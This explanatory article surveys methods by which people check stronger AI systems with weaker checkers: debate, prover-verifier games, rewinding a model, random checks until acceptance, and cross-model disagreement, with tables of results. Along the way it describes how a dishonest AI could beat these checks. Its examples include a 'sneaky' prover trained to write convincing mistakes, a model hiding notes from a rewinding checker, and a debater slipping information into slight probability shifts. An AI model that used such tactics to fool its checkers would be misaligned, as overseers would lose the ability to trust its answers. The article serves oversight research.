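Many long arguments lack this property. If each of 12,149 independent steps has a 99.999 per cent chance of being true, the chance that they are all true is 89 per cent. If each has a 99.99 per cent chance, it is only 30 per cent. A judge could hardly tell those probabilities apart for a single step, so a dishonest estimator might defeat a true claim by slightly lowering the estimate for every step. The protocol therefore helps most when several separate lines of evidence support a conclusion, because the conclusion can then survive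 a small mistake in one of them.

### Training models to be easier to check

Developers can also train the producer to explain its answers so that a weaker checker can follow them. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2024 with school mathematics problems, using a method called a prover-verifier game. They trained a small verifier to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger model, the prover, earned reward for getting the verifier to accept correct solutions in its "helpful" role and wrong solutions in its "sneaky" role. The researchers then retrained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the process.

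People with limited time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky prover's. The method can make honest work clearer, but it can also be used to train a model to write convincing mistakes. The method also relied on known answers, which developers don't have for the questions they most need help with.

Later work used verifiers with stronger guarantees. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes the self-proving models of Noga Amit and colleagues, which learn to answer a problem and then prove to a fixed checking program that the answer is right. The program rejects false answers with high probability whatever the model does, as in the sum-check protocol. But this works only for calculations that already have an interactive proof.

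### Rewinding the producer

Debate gives no protection if both systems are dishonest. Guan and colleagues avoid relying on an honest debater by using the fact that whoever runs a model can save its exact state and restore it later, which is impossible with a human witness. The restored model has no record of anything that happened in between.

Suppose a model reaches a verdict by combining a million small judgements. A person could make any one of these, but not all of them. A simplified version of the check goes like this:

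1. The model works out its verdict and a full record of the judgements and calculations behind it.
2. The checker saves the model's state and asks for one entry in the record.
3. The checker restores the saved state and asks for another entry, repeating this as often as necessary.
4. The checker tests whether the entries are consistent and compares a random sample of the judgements with a person's own.

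Without rewinding, a dishonest model could make up each entry to suit the questions it had already received. After rewinding, it can't know those earlier questions, so its replies must in effect come from a fixed record. Mahadev's protocol uses cryptography to constrain a quantum computer in a similar way, but unlike rewinding, it depends on an unproved assumption.

The guarantee applies only to verdicts that would stay the same if a small share of the judgements changed. A false verdict must then rest on many false judgements, so a random sample is likely to include one. In one experiment, the calculation consulted a simple image classifier up to 67 million times. The checker typically needed to consult it only about 76 times to keep the chance of accepting a wrong result at about one in a trillion.

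Guan and colleagues suggest using such methods to train a model that reads hundreds of pages of company records and decides which laws the company has broken. But a single email can settle that question, and then the guarantee does not apply. The guarantee also fails if the model can store notes where the checker does not restore them, which would be a practical problem with AI agents that can write files or send messages.

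### Accepting a claim after enough checks

Zhang and colleagues consider a person who questions one AI system and may make mistakes while checking its replies. In their example, an AI system has drawn up a conference timetable and claims it has no clashes. Before the conversation starts, the organiser lists every requirement, such as two sessions with the same speaker not overlapping. The organiser then repeatedly picks a requirement at random, checks it against the original records, and rejects the timetable if the check fails.

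To know when to accept, the organiser needs two numbers. One is q, the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the organiser carries out correctly. The other is c, the lowest chance that the organiser does carry it out correctly. The chance that a false claim passes is then at most

1 − c(1 − q)

The organiser multiplies these limits together, one for each check passed, and accepts the claim once the product falls to a chosen error rate. Zhang and colleagues prove that this rule keeps the chance of ever accepting a false claim at or below that rate, whatever strategy the AI system uses.

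The number of checks needed may be impractical. If a timetable has 100 requirements and violates one, a random check will miss the violation 99 times in 100, so q is 0.99. If the organiser checks correctly 90 per cent of the time, the limit for each check is 0.991, and the organiser needs 332 checks to reduce the error rate to 5 per cent. Going through the whole list twice would take only 200 checks and miss the violation about 1 time in 100, if the organiser's mistakes are unrelated.

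Random checks work far better when a false claim is likely to fail any one of them. For example, a quick test of whether two large grids of numbers were multiplied correctly catches a wrong result at least half the time. If a person carries out each test correctly 99 per cent of the time, five tests reduce the chance of accepting a wrong result to about 3 per cent. But each extra test adds a chance of rejecting a correct result by mistake.

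Smaller checks are useful only if people can get them right, and nobody has measured how reliably people carry out such checks while an AI system is trying to confuse them. Zhang and colleagues mention a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges disagreed widely about individual steps, and their combined verdict was unreliable.

### Honest debaters who steer the judge

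Even a judge who reaches the right verdict may pick up other beliefs from the debate. Holland and colleagues imagine a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The debater who correctly argues that the bridge is unsafe can choose among several pieces of true evidence. If the debater picks those that hint at neglected maintenance, the judge may come to blame the maintenance crew, even though nobody argued that point and the opponent had no reason to contest it.

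In one mathematical model of debate, a debater reports a series of probabilities, shifting each one slightly up or down to convey a message. An opponent can challenge a report that is clearly inaccurate, but shifts below a certain size have almost no effect on who wins. The information in these small shifts adds up from round to round, so a long debate can reveal a great deal about a question that was not under discussion.

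As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the opponent also object when the reports keep drifting in the same direction. Because random errors tend to cancel out over many rounds and a deliberate drift does not, checking 100 rounds together can expose a drift about a tenth the size of the smallest one detectable in a single round. The judge has to do more work, and the remedy deals only with this kind of steering, so it would not stop a debater from choosing which true facts about a bridge to mention.

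### Whether the helper must be as strong as the producer

Most of the debate experiments used copies of the same model as debaters, so they show little about whether a weaker AI can help people check a stronger one. In the *LLM Wardens* experiment, however, warnings from a weaker AI system roughly halved the success of a manipulative adviser. Such help may stop being useful when the questions get harder.

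Zhang and colleagues report simulations in which one model, the producer, proposed an answer and another, the checker, questioned it before accepting or rejecting it. They used GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, which is harder. The table shows how often the checker accepted the producer's original answer.

| Questions | Producer | Checker | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
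|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | 14.9% | 66.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 4.4% | 54.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | 32.1% | 25.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.9% | 73.5% |

Haiku was useful for checking Sonnet's answers to the science questions. On the harder exam, though, it accepted wrong answers at least as readily as right ones, so its approval was no evidence that an answer was right. A checker that can't follow the subject may only be able to question the parts of an answer it partly understands.

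Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested whether a model of the same size but from a different family could do the job. Their checker does not write a critique. It reads the producer's answer, and they calculate how surprising it finds each word:

surprise = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the checker gave each word of the answer. A one-word answer with a probability of 0.5 scores 2, and one with a probability of 0.01 scores 100. In the paper's example, a Llama model's answer is that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and a Qwen model gives that year a low probability.

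The evaluation measured the chance that a wrong answer scores higher than a right one, which would be 0.5 if the score were useless. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the average was 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the producer's own uncertainty. Some of the best results came from models of equal size, such as 0.90 when Qwen-7B checked OLMo-7B. A larger gap in ability between producer and checker did not improve the results.

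On TriviaQA, where models supply an answer instead of choosing one, ability did matter. The average was 0.78 when the checker was much more accurate than the producer and 0.59 when the two were close in accuracy. For Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B, which were almost equally accurate, it was 0.42, worse than chance.

These results do not show that a weaker checker is enough. Models of the same size can differ in ability, and Qwen-7B answered 72 per cent of the MMLU questions correctly while OLMo-7B answered 56 per cent. Gorbett and Jana tested no checker that was less accurate than its producer, and all of their models were small. Having the checker answer the question itself and comparing the two answers worked better on average, though it takes more computation.

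### Errors that producer and helper share

Gorbett and Jana found that disagreement between two models doesn't help detect errors when both make the same mistake. Suppose the producer and the helper each get 10 answers in 100 wrong. They will both be wrong on about 1 question in 100 if their errors are unrelated, but on 10 if their errors are identical. In that case, the helper will approve all the producer's mistakes.

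Models from different companies may share errors because they learn from much of the same text. If they do, checking an answer with several models may not catch a mistake that one model would miss. People can test for this by counting how often models make the same mistake on questions with known answers. But the result may not carry over to harder questions, where nobody has the answers.

Debate offers some protection when people assign the two answers in advance, because one debater has to argue for the truth even if it would not have chosen to. On an open question, though, the systems propose the answers themselves, and the judge can choose only between those. In the 1860s, for example, the judge of a debate about whether a hypothetical planet, Vulcan, explained Mercury's orbit could not have picked Einstein's theory of gravity.
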